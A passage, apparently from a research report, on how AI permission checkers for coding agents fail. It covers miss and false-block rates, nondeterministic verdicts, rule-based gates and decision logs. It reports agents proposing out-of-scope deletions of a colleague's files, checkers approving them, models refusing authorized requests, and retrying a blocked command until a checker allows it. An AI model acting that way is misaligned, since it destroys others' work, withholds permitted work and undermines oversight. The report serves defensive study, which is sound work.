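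Giving the checker more facts did not solve the problem either. The researchers tested nine models with a common procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. Overall, the models missed 58% of cases with the usual inputs, 62% when they also received the output of the agent's tools, and 59% when they received the owner and status of each object as well. But the added facts reduced false blocks from 25% to 16%.

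The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope. For a file clean-up, the sentence might allow the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and component, without listing the files. The table gives the results for each product's own checker on the same recorded actions. Its starting figures differ from the earlier ones because some verdicts changed when the researchers resubmitted the same actions.

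| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope explicitly lowered both error rates, although the drop in Codex's false blocks was just short of statistical significance. Most changes that make a checker stricter lower one error rate and raise the other. The extra facts also became useful once the scope was explicit, because a checker told to allow only the employee's own files still has to find out which files those are. In the common procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, adding tool outputs cut them to 2%, and adding the objects' current details cut them to 1%.

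Some of the remaining mistakes were approvals of actions that Codex's checker had correctly rated as poorly authorised. The checker rates how well the user authorised an action separately from how risky the action is. When the scope was stated, it gave most out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating, but it still approved 16 of the 30 that it also rated medium risk, usually reasoning that the effect was small or reversible. An organisation that wants its limits observed regardless of risk would need to state that in the checker's instructions.

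Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the added sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of its tasks in the correct state, up from 25%. In the office case, writing "only mine" might have prevented the dangerous proposal as well as its approval.

This is the best result any remedy achieved in these studies, but it depended on complete and correct statements, which the researchers took from the answer key. They did not test partial or mistaken ones. In practice, someone has to know the limit and think to write it down. The employee in the office case did not do so, and lost the colleague's files as a result.

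Research on other models supports the value of clear rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared models built to judge whether an action breaks a policy. When given only definitions of the rules, eleven of the models caught 79% to 89% of violations. When also given examples, each of these caught more than 95% and had a lower false-alarm rate.

AI models sometimes refuse authorized requests even when the permissions are clear. *SudoBench* (2026) tests agents on pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. When models had been carrying out both requests, explicit authorization information helped them carry out only the authorized one. It did not reduce the number of pairs in which the model refused both. Those refusals were common when the request involved personnel, finance or board material, even though the person asking had permission.

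Some decisions also depend on how the agent arrived at an action, which a written scope may not reveal. *Same Action, Different Justification*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses matched pairs with the same tool, target and parameters that differ only in whether a genuine chain of instructions led from the user to the action. A model given the user's input and the proposed action could tell the two apart in the two families of pairs where the user's intent was visible, but it scored 0% on the other three. In a further test in the paper, three models all scored near zero when the answer depended on what one party had delegated to another or on whether the chain could be verified. In the latter case, they mostly erred by allowing the action.

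Those failures occurred because nothing in the models' input distinguished one half of the pair from the other. The researchers' own system separated every pair because it had trusted records of where each instruction came from. But it could not verify whether the content passed along a valid chain was correct.

### People and unclear limits

None of the coding-agent benchmarks asked people to judge the same unclear cases. The closest evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. For example, the assistant might read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, or permanently delete an old work timesheet.

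Participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 cases of overreach, a miss rate of 40%. The miss rate among Anthropic's testers was 86%, but the participants had an easier task. The prompts described each action in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had frequent reminders that something might be wrong.

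Another group decided only on the actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach, along with three of the eleven actions the task required, and participants still approved 46% of the overreach. A third group first set standing rules for categories such as spending and deletion. They mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action.

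It is debatable whether these approvals were errors. Nearly nine in ten participants in the first group allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have thought it a good idea. A user who knowingly approves something new extends the permission, but an AI checker has no authority to do that. This defence covers only the user's own affairs, so it would not excuse approving an unrequested action on a colleague's files.

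Phone permissions allow a more direct comparison of people and models. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about whether apps should have access to things such as their location or contacts. Six language models judged the same requests and agreed with the majority of people on 75% to 86% of them, depending on the model.

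The researchers marked six requests as ones to refuse because the app had no evident need for the data. People refused these only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while two other models refused only three. For six requests that an app could not work without, people refused 8% of the time and the models never did. These scores indicate large differences between models, but there were too few clear-cut requests to estimate error rates precisely.

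When Groschupp and colleagues also gave a model each person's own description of their privacy preferences, its agreement with that person's choices rose only from 66% to 70%. When the model and the person disagreed on whether to allow access, the person later sided with the model 49% of the time. The researchers used these changes of mind and the marked requests to estimate that the model succeeded in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of request. But participants had read the model's explanation before reconsidering, so the researchers could not tell whether the model's good judgment or its persuasive writing had changed their minds. The decisions were also hypothetical, and participants may have been inclined to trust the apps because they were well known.

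### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose an organisation's agents propose 10,000 actions in a month, 50 of which are dangerous. Human approvers would let about 43 of the dangerous actions through at the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, while the checker would let through about 5.5 at its rate of 11%.

If the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the 9,950 harmless actions, as in Anthropic's March test, it would stop about 40 of them in addition to the 44 or 45 dangerous ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be mistakes. In a second month with only five dangerous actions out of 10,000, it would still stop about 40 harmless ones, and about nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes. The checker would be no worse, but the people reading its blocks would have more reason to ignore them. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide, since a checker that approved everything would be right 99.5%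 of the time in the first month.

The result also depends on what kind of danger the 50 actions pose. If 25 are obviously dangerous and 25 break unstated limits, an 11% miss rate applies only to the first group, where the checker would miss about 3. At the rates in the November study, it would miss between 13 and 23 of the second group, for a total of roughly 16 to 26.

These totals are not forecasts. The 50 dangerous actions are invented, the 11% comes from planted commands, the 0.4% from the work of Anthropic's employees, and the 54% to 93% from tasks that researchers deliberately made ambiguous. In ordinary use, the mix of requests will differ and the products will have changed. A mistaken approval raises no alert, so an organisation that wants to know its own miss rate has to sample the actions its checker approved and have someone who knows the work judge them. That rate would also matter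 to a court deciding whether relying on the checker was negligent.

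## Can an AI checker's decision be reproduced?

If the employer submits the same command again to find out why the checker approved the deletion of the colleague's files, neither a second approval nor a block will reliably show whether the first approval was due to chance. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and the second request may not match the first even if the command does.

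### Exact replay, decision stability and reconstruction

Reproducing a decision can mean three things. Exact replay means running the same model on the same input and getting an identical output. Decision stability is how often repeated runs give the same allow-or-block verdict, even if the wording of the reasoning differs. Reconstruction means establishing what the checker received and returned, without running it again.

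Exact replay is most useful to engineers. If a checker's output varies from run to run, an engineer who has changed its instructions can't tell from one test whether a different verdict came from the new instructions or from chance. Before releasing a checker, engineers also need to know how stable its verdicts are.

An investigator needs reconstruction first. Unless the employer kept the text that the checker read, nobody can tell whether it showed that the files belonged to someone else. The investigator also needs stability when rerunning the check with one fact changed, because an unstable checker may change its verdict even if that fact made no difference. A court also needs reconstruction, since it mostly has to establish what happened on one occasion, as in Pintarich's case. Stability would matter to a court if the parties disputed whether the checker was reliable.

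Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, similarly argue that in regulated software development an auditor has to be able to trace how a result came to be accepted, but doesn't need the model to produce the same tokens again. They would record the starting state, the prompt, the model version and settings, the tools and permissions, the steps taken and the outcome of each check. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on real projects.

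### Why the same request can get a different verdict

Some variation is deliberate. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the usual formula step by step. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a checker scores "allow" 2.2 points above "block" and every other token has a negligible chance. The probability that it allows the action is about 90% at a temperature of 1 and about 99% at 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

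The random draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed and probabilities therefore produce the same token.

A temperature of zero should therefore make the output repeatable, but it often doesn't, because the scores can shift slightly. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

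Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences between repeated runs to the way servers batch requests. A server handles several customers' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' requests can change the rounding in the calculations for the employee's request. Engineers had often blamed the parallel cores of graphics chips, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. But repeating one matrix multiplication on a graphics chip 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, although many cores were working at once.

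These differences matter mainly in close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities changed over 50 runs in which other requests shared the batch. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably. At a temperature of zero, a checker that gives "allow" a probability of 99.9% will almost certainly give the same answer again, but one that gives it 50.1% may not.

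Longer outputs are also harder to reproduce. The first stage of Claude Code's checker outputs a single token, so two runs can differ in only one place. The second stage writes out its reasoning, and a different token at any point can change the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that two runs of the same request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once they differed, they rarely matched again for long.

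A model's reasoning can vary between runs and still lead to the same answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave an openly available model 1,319 maths problems at three levels of server load, with random sampling turned off. The text changed on 790 problems, so exact replay failed for most of the set, but the final answer changed on only 33 (about 2.5%). Permission verdicts may be less stable than maths answers, because a checker can be almost as likely to approve a vague request as to refuse it.

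The checker can also change between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) says that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it. A product update could also reword the checker's instructions. In either case, an employer who reruns the check a month later may be testing a different checker.

The last cause is missing context, which a seed can't restore. Software assembles the checker's input at the moment of the check, and a saved chat may not match it. Claude Code, for example, removes some material and adds other text. The reviewer in Codex can look things up itself, but it can't inspect the colleague's files after they have been deleted. Hydari and Iqbal recommend keeping the assembled input and replaying recorded tool results.

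### What exact replay costs

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The lab also showed that engineers can remove the variation caused by batches.

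The company then rewrote the operations whose order of addition depended on batch size so that the order stayed the same, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

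SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, added a deterministic mode based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% with the mode's two faster configurations. In one test, a prompt that had produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials produced only one in deterministic mode. Users can also set a seed for each request, which makes even random sampling repeatable. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

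That slowdown can affect people who don't need determinism. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together in SGLang, and only one had to be deterministic. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens at full speed. For requests that need determinism, it then recalculates the tokens in groups of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same, and releases those that match. If a token doesn't match, it goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. Other requests skip the recalculation. This could suit AI checkers, because their verdicts probably make up a small share of an agent's output, but someone may later want to audit them.

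Two other methods keep more of the ordinary software. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a fixed shape, since most of the standard operations give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape. Xin and colleagues fix only the values through which the batch influences the choice of operation. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. That slowdown is small enough that speed is no longer a strong reason to do without exact replay.

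A deterministic mode has to be tested on the model in question. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, on two models. They varied the batch, how the software divided the prompt, and whether it reused earlier calculations. On a Llama model, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in every comparison. On a Gemma model, every deterministic configuration of both programs produced some mismatches in all of the tests. Qin and colleagues then built their own system, with a computer-checked proof of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons. It was slower than the programs' ordinary modes and SGLang's deterministic mode.

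These methods also depend on keeping the whole setup. Xin and colleagues' system produces matching outputs only if the model, the deployment and the chosen settings stay the same. To replay a decision two years later, an employer would need the old model, the old software and compatible hardware, as well as the saved input.

### Do hosted services offer exact replay?

Most organisations use a model on the provider's servers, where they control little of this. The large hosted services generally do not promise exact replay. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI offers a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the underlying setup changes, but promises only "mostly consistent" output. A customer can use the fingerprint to detect some changes but not to undo them.

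Pan (2026) describes a software team whose test relied on a fixed seed always giving the same output. The test passed about a hundred times, then began to fail about once in fifty runs. The provider had promised only "best-effort determinism" in its documentation. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026), also on Pan's site, observes that no hosted provider charges customers the extra cost of true reproducibility.

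Customers are also losing some control over sampling. According to the software vendor Future AGI, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent Claude models reject temperature settings, as does GPT-6 when its reasoning is on. Customers can't set the temperature to zero if their checker runs on one of these models.

Logital AI, a small service, claims in *Exact Same AI Output, Every Time* that it returns identical responses to the same prompt and seed, and suggests storing both for audits. An organisation can also run a downloadable model itself with vLLM or SGLang in deterministic mode, which is better documented. It could then use a checking procedure like Qwen Code's, which Yang and colleagues reconstructed to run with any model. Customers of Claude Code or Codex who keep the default checker don't have this option.

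### The same 24 actions on three passes

The experiments on serving software used maths problems and general questions, but Yang and colleagues tested permission verdicts by putting the same out-of-scope actions to each product's checker more than once. Claude Code's checker judged 24 of these actions during the original tasks and twice more when the researchers resubmitted them. It wrongly allowed 13 the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third.

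At least six verdicts must therefore have changed between the last two passes, which had totals of 10 and 16. The number could be as high as 22, because a switch from allow to block cancels out a switch the other way in the totals.

If the checker had decided each action at random, with a 54% chance of allowing it (its miss rate on the first pass), the number of misses would usually fall within two or three of 13. The real counts spread about that far. Three passes are too few to show that its decisions were that random for every action. It may have made the same decision each time on some actions and varied on the rest.

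Codex's checker was much steadier. It wrongly allowed 78 of its 84 out-of-scope actions on the first pass and 77 on each of the next two. But after the researchers added the scope to each request, it allowed 17 on one pass and 22 on another, so at least five verdicts changed.

### How often two runs agree

If a checker allows a particular action with probability p and its runs are independent, two runs both allow it with probability p² and both block it with probability (1 − p)². The two runs therefore agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

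| Chance of an allow (p) | Both allow | Both block | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 98.01% | 0.01% | 98.02% |

Even if a checker allows an action nine times in ten, two runs of the same check will disagree 18% of the time. If the employer reruns the check on the colleague's files once and gets a block, this doesn't show that the original record is false or that the first approval was a fluke, since such a checker would still block one run in ten.

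The formula also applies when an investigator changes a fact to test whether it affected the decision. Suppose p is 0.5 and the investigator adds a detail that makes no difference to the checker. A quarter of the time, the checker will still allow the original request and block the altered one, so the detail will falsely appear to matter. The investigator would have to run each version many times. Even after 20 runs that split evenly, p could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.7.

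The formula applies to one action at a time. A checker that always allows half of a set of forbidden actions and always blocks the other half has a miss rate of 50%, and it gives the same verdict whenever an action is rechecked. A checker that allows or blocks each action at random, with equal probability, has the same average miss rate, but two checks of the same action agree only half the time. An organisation therefore can't work out a checker's stability from its miss rate and has to check the same actions repeatedly.

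### Why a verdict should be stored and held

Rerunning the checker produces a new decision, so a system should store each verdict and act on the stored one. If a program crashes after the checker approves a command but before the command runs, the restarted program should look up the stored verdict instead of asking the checker again. Otherwise the record could show both an approval and a block for the same proposed action, with no way to tell which was the decision.

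A block also needs to stay in force when an agent resubmits the identical command. Suppose a checker has a 10% chance of allowing a forbidden deletion each time it reviews the command. The chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, after three tries and about 65% after ten. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row restricts such retries but doesn't eliminate them. If the system kept the first block in force, the chance would stay at 10%.

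Keeping a checker's verdict makes sense only while the action and the facts behind it stay the same. If the checker approves a command to delete everything in a folder and someone then adds files to that folder, the command would delete more than the checker approved, so the system should check it again.

Mandl and colleagues use a similar idea in their design. Agents may work differently from run to run, but each result has to pass a check against conditions set in advance. An accepted result becomes a fixed checkpoint, so later work can start from it without repeating the earlier steps. They acknowledge that when a second model gives the approval, the check varies too, and they leave open when such a check can reliably contain the variation. Storing the second model's verdict keeps it from changing later, but the verdict still depended partly on chance.

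### What a repeatable verdict can hide

Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the default goal. A language model can produce a range of outputs, and fixing one hides the rest. Rare but dangerous outputs may appear only when testers sample repeatedly and reword the prompt, so a test that runs each prompt once can make a model look safer than it is. If a checker has a 49% chance of allowing a forbidden deletion, a deterministic version that always picks the more likely verdict will block it every time. Someone reading that verdict could not tell that a small change in wording might reverse it.

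This is a good reason for engineers to test a checker with many samples and many versions of each request, but a weaker reason to leave live decisions unrepeatable. If engineers set a seed for each request, as SGLang allows, they can draw a hundred different samples and still replay any one of them. If the system exposes the probability behind a verdict, they can also record it, so that an investigator could see whether an approval was a close call.

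Joshi and colleagues also warn that once an attacker finds an input that defeats a deterministic model, that input will work every time. Random verdicts offer little protection, because an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get a favourable one.

A checker can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose it has a 90% chance of allowing an action that it should block. If an engineer ran it three times and took the majority verdict, two runs of this new procedure would agree about 95% of the time instead of 82%, but the chance of wrongly allowing the action would rise to about 97%. Requiring all three runs to allow the action would reduce that chance to about 73%, but it would also block more legitimate work.

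Qin and colleagues also separate reproducibility from correctness. They call a system deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state for the random sampling always produce identical scores and tokens, for as many tokens as both runs have produced, whether or not the outputs are right. Codex's checker, for example, was consistent on the unclear requests but wrong about nearly all the out-of-scope actions.

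If 20 reruns with the saved input all approved the deletion of the colleague's files, the employer could largely rule out chance as the cause of the approval. It would then have to look for the fault in the checker's instructions or in the wording of the request.

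## Does it help to give fixed rules or a human the final word?

An organisation that doesn't want chance to affect its approvals can give the AI checker a smaller job. The checker might only describe the proposed action and leave the verdict to a written rule, or it might decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. Either way, somebody still has to make a judgment about the colleague's files, but at a different point.

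### The case against a model's verdict

Windley (2025), in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, calls it a category error to let a language model decide who may access what: "If your access control lives in a prompt, it isn't access control." Windley argues that a prompt expresses what people want a model to do but can't enforce it, and that models have no real understanding of obligation or consequence. Other software should therefore decide what is permitted before the model sees any sensitive data.

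Engineers at Oracle apply similar reasoning to agents that act. Their core rule is that "an agent never approves its own action", and their prototype puts every action through two checks. The first compares the action with the user's request, which the prototype locks at the start so that the agent can't widen it. The second uses Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, to apply the company's rules. In their example, a user who has permission to delete files asks only to see a sales report. If the agent tries to delete the report, the first check blocks it. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the first check may allow it, but the second blocks it.

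A company rule could have saved the colleague's files, but locking the request would not have, because the employee did ask for stale files to be deleted. OPA tests facts that other software supplies, such as a file's owner, against rules written in a language called Rego. One condition could be `input.resource.owner == input.subject.id`, which holds only if the file belongs to the person making the request. With that condition, OPA would have denied the deletion without interpreting "stale files".

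*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states as a theorem that if every action must pass through a correctly built, deterministic gate outside the model, nothing the model writes can bring about an action that the gate denies. This guarantee is only as good as the gate's rules, though, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that turning a policy into executable rules does not prove that the policy is complete.

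### Tasks nobody foresaw

The ownership rule would also stop an employee from clearing out a former colleague's files. Somebody would have to write an exception, and later another for files that two people share. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella of Cisco argue in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (2025) that a fixed list of tasks and permissions fails because agents come up with tasks for which no policy exists.

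Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how badly rules can fail outside the areas they were written for. Yang tested 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. On two sets of actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed about 6%, but their developers had tuned them on one set and patched them after testing on the other. On a third set, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules did not target, they missed 46 of 87 actions (53%).

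The same experiment supports using rules and models together. Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one AI judge missed 10.5%, but both missed only 1.3%. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, so adding a second model helped less than its own miss rate would suggest. The experiment gave the rules and judges only the proposed action, not the user's request, so the results mainly concern actions that look dangerous on their own. A rule and a model could easily both have passed an ordinary command to delete old test files that the user had not authorized.

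### MetaPermit: the model labels and the rules decide

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, divide the work within each decision. For every proposed action, a model answers five questions by choosing from fixed lists of labels:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the goal directly, as a necessary preliminary, as an optional extra, or not at all?
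- Do the details of the command fit the request?

A policy engine then checks its rules in order and applies the first that matches. It denies an action if the user wanted none, if the goal is incomprehensible, or if the tool or the details don't fit. It also denies a high-risk action if the goal is ambiguous or the tool is only an optional extra. It allows the remaining low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the goal is clear. In all other cases, including when the model's answer is garbled, it denies the action.

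In the office case, the model would presumably label the employee as wanting an action, permanent deletion as high-risk and the delete command as directly serving the goal. The verdict would then depend on the other two labels.

| Label for the goal | Label for the command's details | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fit the request | Allow |
| Ambiguous | Fit the request | Deny, and tell the agent to ask the user |
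| Clear or ambiguous | Don't fit the request | Deny |

The middle row is the best outcome, because the agent would ask the employee to specify whose files they meant. But a model that would have approved the deletion outright might also label the request "clear", and the rules would then allow the command whenever they received that label.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 cases in which planted text tried to redirect the agent. With a large Qwen model, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time without a defence and never with MetaPermit, but the agent completed only 50% of users' tasks, down from 62%. With a MiniMax model, completion fell from 63% to 54%, and no attack led to a harmful action. Most of the loss was in open-ended tasks, which are the main reason for involving a model. On one set of software-project tasks, the Qwen agent's completion rate fell from 69% to 19%.

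Results were worse when the same model gave the verdict directly. In a smaller sample, the Qwen agent completed 29% of tasks with MetaPermit and 13% with direct verdicts, and the direct verdicts also let a few attacks through. None of these tests covers the office case, where the request was sincere and nobody was attacking.

The researchers also ran 50 authorization queries 20 times each. The model's five labels were identical in all 20 runs for only three queries. When fixed rules turned those labels into a verdict, the verdict was identical for 21 queries, because different labels often lead to the same verdict. When the model gave the verdict directly, it was identical for 16. That difference is small, and even with fixed rules the verdict changed at least once for 29 of the 50 queries.

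The larger gain is for an investigator. If the employer saved the labels, anyone can rerun the rules on them, get the original verdict and see that the approval depended on the label "clear". The employer can also ask whoever wrote the rules why clear requests may lead to permanent deletion. But the rules can't test whether the label was right, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. *ActGov* (2026), a similar design, uses a model only to extract facts, such as whether part of a command came from the user or from an untrusted email. It too relies on the model to get those facts right.

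### Mandato: a signed mandate sets the limits

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) takes the model out of the decision altogether. A person or organisation signs a digital mandate that sets out what an agent may do on its behalf. Racioppi modelled it on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law so that lawyers would recognise it. For each tool, the mandate can restrict the details of a command, cap the number or total value of actions, and specify whether actions run automatically, wait for a person's confirmation or are forbidden. The mandate has an expiry date, and the signer can revoke it early.

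A program between the agent and its tools compares each command with the mandate. It verifies the signature and the dates, finds the entry for the tool, and tests each restriction and cap. If the command passes every check, it runs or waits for confirmation, as the mandate specifies. Otherwise, the program denies it. An agent can pass some of its authority to another agent but can't enlarge it, for example by changing "wait for confirmation" to "run automatically".

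Suppose the employee's manager signs a mandate for clean-up work that allows automatic deletion anywhere in the shared folder. The agent still deletes the colleague's files, but the employer now knows who allowed such deletions to run unattended. Even a manager who thinks of ownership can't easily write a rule about it, because the restrictions test only details in the command, and a delete command usually includes file names but not owners. The manager could instead limit deletion to each employee's own subfolder, ask for a deletion tool that requires an owner's name, or make every deletion wait for confirmation.

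The manager now exercises judgment when drafting, which can be done in advance, with time to consult the people who use the folder. A mistake in the draft affects every later decision, but it only has to be corrected once. Racioppi writes that "constraints bound authority, not judgment", meaning that an agent can stay within its mandate and still do something foolish. The system is still being built, and Racioppi has published a plan for testing it but no results.

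A manager who can't write rules might ask a model to draft them from plain English. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested this on 372 statements. A single prompt produced rules that passed the researchers' tests for only 15% of the statements. The rate was low mostly because the model often wrote no rule at all. A staged process with automatic checks reached 50%. Both methods produced rules for five statements that limited access to the user's own records. The single prompt dropped that limit in three of the five, while the staged process kept it in all of them.

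The staged process looked for phrases such as "their own records" in the original statement and sent the draft back if the rule had no matching condition. Five cases are very few, and the method can't recover a limit that nobody wrote down. The employee's request contained no phrase that set one. The choice of model also matters. *AutoCedar* (2026) cites earlier work in which drafts by reasoning models matched the intended policy 93.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for other models.

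### Cisco's design: doubtful cases go to a person

Fleming and colleagues let the model decide ordinary cases. An agent submits a task, and the model drafts a set of permissions for it. Each tool already has a risk score, and the model combines the scores, for example by taking the highest. It also estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If the combined risk score or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the request goes to a security officer. Otherwise, the system issues a temporary token that lets the agent use those permissions.

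In one of the researchers' two worked examples, an agent wants to isolate a hacked database and restore a backup. The firewall change has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10, above the threshold of 8.0, and the model's uncertainty is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.6. In the other, an agent reads sales leads and posts a count to a chat channel. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the task without involving a person. The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers report no tests.

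If the employer gave file deletion a risk score of 6 and the model judged a clean-up to be routine, with an uncertainty of 0.2, no person would see the task. Lowering the risk threshold to 5 would send it to the security officer, along with every other clean-up. The score is attached to the tool or the folder, so it would be the same for the employee's files and the colleague's. The officer would also need to see the owners' names to make a better decision than the model.

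*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives how sure a model should be before it acts without asking. If the model is right with probability p, acting without asking has an average cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Asking takes a reviewer's time, which also has a cost. The model should therefore ask whenever p is below 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). If a review costs $5 and a lost file costs $500, the model should act alone only if it is at least 99% sure. If the file can be restored for $20, 75% is enough.

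This works only if the model's confidence is accurate. The researchers tested eight models, now superseded, on predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models were right 75% to 80% of the time on average, but their choices about when to ask implied confidence levels of 76% to 97%. Telling a model the costs and letting it reason at length improved its choices. One model chose correctly between acting and asking 87% of the time, up from 65%.

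Yan found a similar problem when a model sorted 120 software tools by their consequences to let users forbid a whole category, such as deletion. The model's errors let through 14% of the tools that such a ban should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence answers to the user reduced this only to 11%, because it gave most of its wrong answers with high confidence. A checker could be just as confident about the colleague's files, since nothing in the request suggests that ownership is in doubt.

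Sending every action to a person can also let dangerous ones through, because reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the simulation shows that escalating less can be safer but not how much an organisation should escalate.

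### Which actions suit which design

Fixed rules and mandates suit frequent, similar actions whose limits someone can state as facts, such as payments to approved suppliers below a set amount. They are also fast. In *NOMOS* (2026), a model turns a written policy into rules once, and each later decision takes about three microseconds. A model that checked decisions of the same kind one at a time made 347 calls over 250 simulated tasks.

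MetaPermit suits more varied work, where the meaning of the request matters and a mistaken denial does little more than prompt a question to the user. It needs a model's answer for almost every action, and a wrong label can still let a harmful action through, so it fits better where people can undo mistakes.

Escalation to a person makes most sense for rare actions that are hard to reverse and can wait. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Deleting old test files can wait for approval, but the response to Cisco's hacked database is urgent, and the design still delays it until an analyst approves it. An organisation may do better to authorise a few emergency measures in advance.

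Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes combining the methods. Fixed rules are applied first, and a model then checks whatever they allow. The model can block an action or send it to a named person, but it can't approve anything the rules have stopped. It may therefore catch something that whoever drafted the rules overlooked, without widening anyone's permission. This is a position paper, and nobody has yet tested the design.

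Organisations can also make agents' actions less dangerous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide what to permit. They recommend that permission systems make it clearer whether an action can be reversed. An employer could go further and bar agents from deleting files, letting them only move files to a holding folder, where the system deletes them after 30 days. That rule requires no judgment about who owns a file or what "stale" means, and the colleague would have had a month to notice the files were missing.

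## What does a tamper-evident decision log supply?

However an organisation divides approvals between rules, models and people, it will sometimes have to show how it reached one. If the colleague complains about the lost files, the employer holds most of the evidence and may also have to pay. Someone could edit an ordinary log to make it look as if the employee confirmed the deletion, and nobody else could tell. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such an edit, though it doesn't prevent one.

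### From a hash to an outside witness

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can serve as a record's fingerprint.

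Each entry in a hash chain contains the hash of the previous entry. The table shows four decisions from the office case, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Decision | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
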